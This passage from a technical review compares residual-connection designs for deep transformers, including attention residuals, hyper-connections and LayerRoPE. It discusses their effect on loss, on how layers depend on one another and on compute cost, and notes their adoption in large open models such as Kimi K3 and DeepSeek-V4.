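$$x_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} p_{k,i}\,v_i, \qquad p_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big(w_k \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\exp\big(w_k \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)},$$

and adds $v_k = F_k(\mathrm{Norm}(x_k))$ to the list of available outputs. Each sublayer has its own learned vector $w_k$, which gives a score to every earlier output. If there are three earlier outputs with scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A sublayer can therefore take most of its input from one particular earlier result. The weights always add up to 1, so the input doesn't keep growing with depth as a pre-norm stream does.

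Both designs change how information moves between layers at one position, but a lower layer at a later position still can't read what a higher layer wrote at an earlier one. Late results therefore remain hard to reuse across tokens.

### Trading width for depth

Wang and colleagues compared ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each, including ordinary pre-norm, LayerNorm Scaling, hyper-connections and attention residuals. They varied the shape from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 32 layers of width 896, and trained each model on about 8 billion tokens. At a fixed size, a deeper model has to be narrower, so adding layers helps only if the benefit exceeds the loss from reducing the width.

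They also measured how strongly layers depended on one another in the 32-layer models. The table gives the share of layer pairs in which skipping the lower layer changed the higher one's update by more than 45%, and the share in which swapping the two changed the model's loss by more than 15%. They left out the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every architecture.

| Architecture | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effects of skipping | Strong effects of swapping |
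|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

Pre-norm models got steadily worse as they became deeper and narrower, while the other two architectures in the table kept improving up to 70 layers of width 640. Narrower models use fewer parameters for their vocabulary, which leaves more for the layers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with about 300 million parameters in the layers of every model and found the same trend.

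Only part of the improvement comes from depth. Hyper-connections beat the best pre-norm model by 0.060 at 32 layers, but they already beat it by 0.030 at 16. The advantage of attention residuals grew from 0.008 to 0.041, so most of it came with the extra layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear benefit. One 500-million-parameter run with hyper-connections failed because its gradients exploded. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections need more careful tuning at larger sizes.

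The shares of strong effects should be read with some caution, because "late" here includes the second quarter of the stack. In a 32-layer model, leaving out the first eight layers leaves 24, which form 276 pairs. In 156 of these, the skipped layer is in the first half of the model. The percentages therefore don't show how much the layers of the second half depend on one another. They also don't separate current from future tokens.

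The skipping score may also mean different things in different architectures. It compares how much the model's internal state changes across a layer with and without the skip. In a pre-norm model, that change is exactly what the layer adds. With attention residuals, the state that Wang and colleagues appear to use is the mixture each layer reads. Suppose one layer gives an earlier output a weight of 0.1 and the next gives it a weight of 0.4. Removing that output changes the difference between the two mixtures even if every later sublayer's output stays the same. This effect could account for some of the rise from 1% to 16%.

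### Costs and cheaper variants

Adding layers increases computation and memory use even when the number of parameters stays the same. Going from 16 to 70 layers increased the computation needed to process a text of 4,096 tokens from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations, and more than doubled the size of the cache. Full attention residuals needed the most memory, because they keep every earlier output available, and hyper-connections took the most GPU time. The extra computation can't be the whole reason for the gains in the deeper models that improved, since pre-norm models got the same increase and became worse.

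Block attention residuals, a version that uses fewer resources, sums sublayer outputs within about eight blocks and lets later sublayers weight the block totals and the current running sum. Its loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. Wang and colleagues found that the first layers gave almost no weight to the running sum and kept reading the embedding, so they worked in parallel instead of building on one another. This was true of the first two layers in the 16-layer model and the first eight in the 32-layer model. They suggest that layers give almost no weight to the running sum until the first block total becomes available. However, the first block in the 32-layer model ends after four layers, so something else must prolong the effect.

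To make training more stable, the constrained version of hyper-connections limits how the streams can mix. Its mixing weights can't be negative, and the weights into each stream add up to 1, as do the weights out of each stream. Repeated mixing makes the streams more alike. If two streams hold 1 and 0 and each step moves 10% of each into the other, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth per step and is about 0.01 after 20 steps. A 32-layer model mixes its streams 64 times. On a measure of how many distinct directions remain after mixing, with a maximum of 4, the constrained version scored about 1.4–1.7 and the original about 2.5–2.8. New sublayer outputs still enter the streams, but the model has fewer separate ways to preserve old ones. The constrained version performed best at 24 layers and did not keep improving with depth.

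Developers of large open models have adopted these more efficient versions. Kimi (2026) lists attention residuals as one of the two main architectural changes in its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks, so even its top sublayers draw on at most nine vectors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes constrained hyper-connections as a way to strengthen the ordinary residual connections in DeepSeek's V4 models.

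K3's width of 7,168 is about 77 times its number of layers, close to the ratio of 76 for the widest and shallowest shape in DepthBench. K3 is therefore not unusually deep and narrow, and its developers may have adopted attention residuals because these improve predictions at ordinary shapes. In DepthBench, the block version with 20 layers did about as well as the full version with 32. The adoption of these designs shows that developers consider them worth using at large scale, but it doesn't show how much the late layers of K3 or V4 contribute.

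### Letting the stream grow up to 512 layers

LayerNorm Scaling and attention residuals both limit how strongly accumulated contributions affect later layers. Srivastava and Kanan instead let the residual stream grow and changed how much each layer reads from it and writes to it. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces the separate normalization gains of each layer with a shared set, which it rotates and rescales according to the layer's position. It also rescales what each sublayer writes. With layers numbered from 0, the scaling factor is

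$$e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta},$$

where the model learns separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the inputs and outputs of attention and MLPs. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is −0.5, this is the factor that LayerNorm Scaling applies to inputs. Srivastava and Kanan started every $\beta$ at −0.5. During the training of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the values for inputs stayed negative, but those for outputs became positive. The factor applied to a sublayer's output ended up 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

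The test of very deep models used a fixed width of 128 and between 48 and 512 layers. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, and its loss fell almost steadily up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even when each method used its own best learning rate. These models had only 18 to 111 million parameters, and extra layers made them larger, so the result does not establish the best shape for a model of a given size. However, pre-norm and LayerNorm Scaling had the same extra parameters and did not benefit from them at the greatest depths.

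The results are evidence against the idea that a growing residual stream is harmful in itself. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream at the top of the model was four times as high with LayerRoPE as with ordinary pre-norm, and 14 times as high as with LayerNorm Scaling, yet LayerRoPE had the lowest loss. The results fit better with the narrower claim that late layers lose influence when their outputs don't grow with the stream. With LayerRoPE, training can easily lengthen those outputs by adjusting a few numbers, without needing larger weights in every late layer.

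Srivastava and Kanan measured loss and variance but did not skip or swap layers. Longer chains of computation could explain why loss keeps falling with depth, but averaging over many similar layers would also lower it. The experiment shows that hundreds of layers can be useful together, but not that they use one another's results.

### Stronger dependence and better computation

Layers can become more dependent on one another because the model has fewer duplicate results. If two layers write the same result and training removes one copy, skipping the remaining layer will disturb every layer that uses that result, even though the model computes nothing new. A layer that is too sensitive to changes in its input would also produce a high score without making good use of earlier results.

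The measurements don't consistently rise with performance. Full attention residuals had more than twice the share of strong skipping effects that hyper-connections had, but a higher loss at both depths. Removing single layers affected performance on school science questions about equally in the hyper-connection and pre-norm models, and only the first layer mattered a great deal. Scores for swapping layers are especially ambiguous. In DepthBench, the models that benefited from depth were more sensitive to layer order, whereas the grown models used their upper layers more but tolerated swaps better.

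Some evidence suggests a real gain in computation. As hyper-connection and attention-residual models became deeper, they got better at predicting the text of maths and science problems as well as ordinary web text. The grown models provide stronger evidence because their loss on ordinary text was almost the same as that of conventional models, so better general prediction can't explain their higher reasoning scores. But growth also leaves the blocks with similar weights, which might raise those scores for reasons unrelated to how many steps a model performs.

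Chains of assignments could help distinguish these explanations. In "a = 3, b = a, c = b", finding c takes more dependent lookups than finding b. If a grown model repeats a lookup in successive blocks, disabling its upper blocks should hurt long chains much more than short ones. Inserting a different intermediate value below those blocks should also change the answer to match. If the model only has fewer spare copies, the damage should depend much less on chain length.
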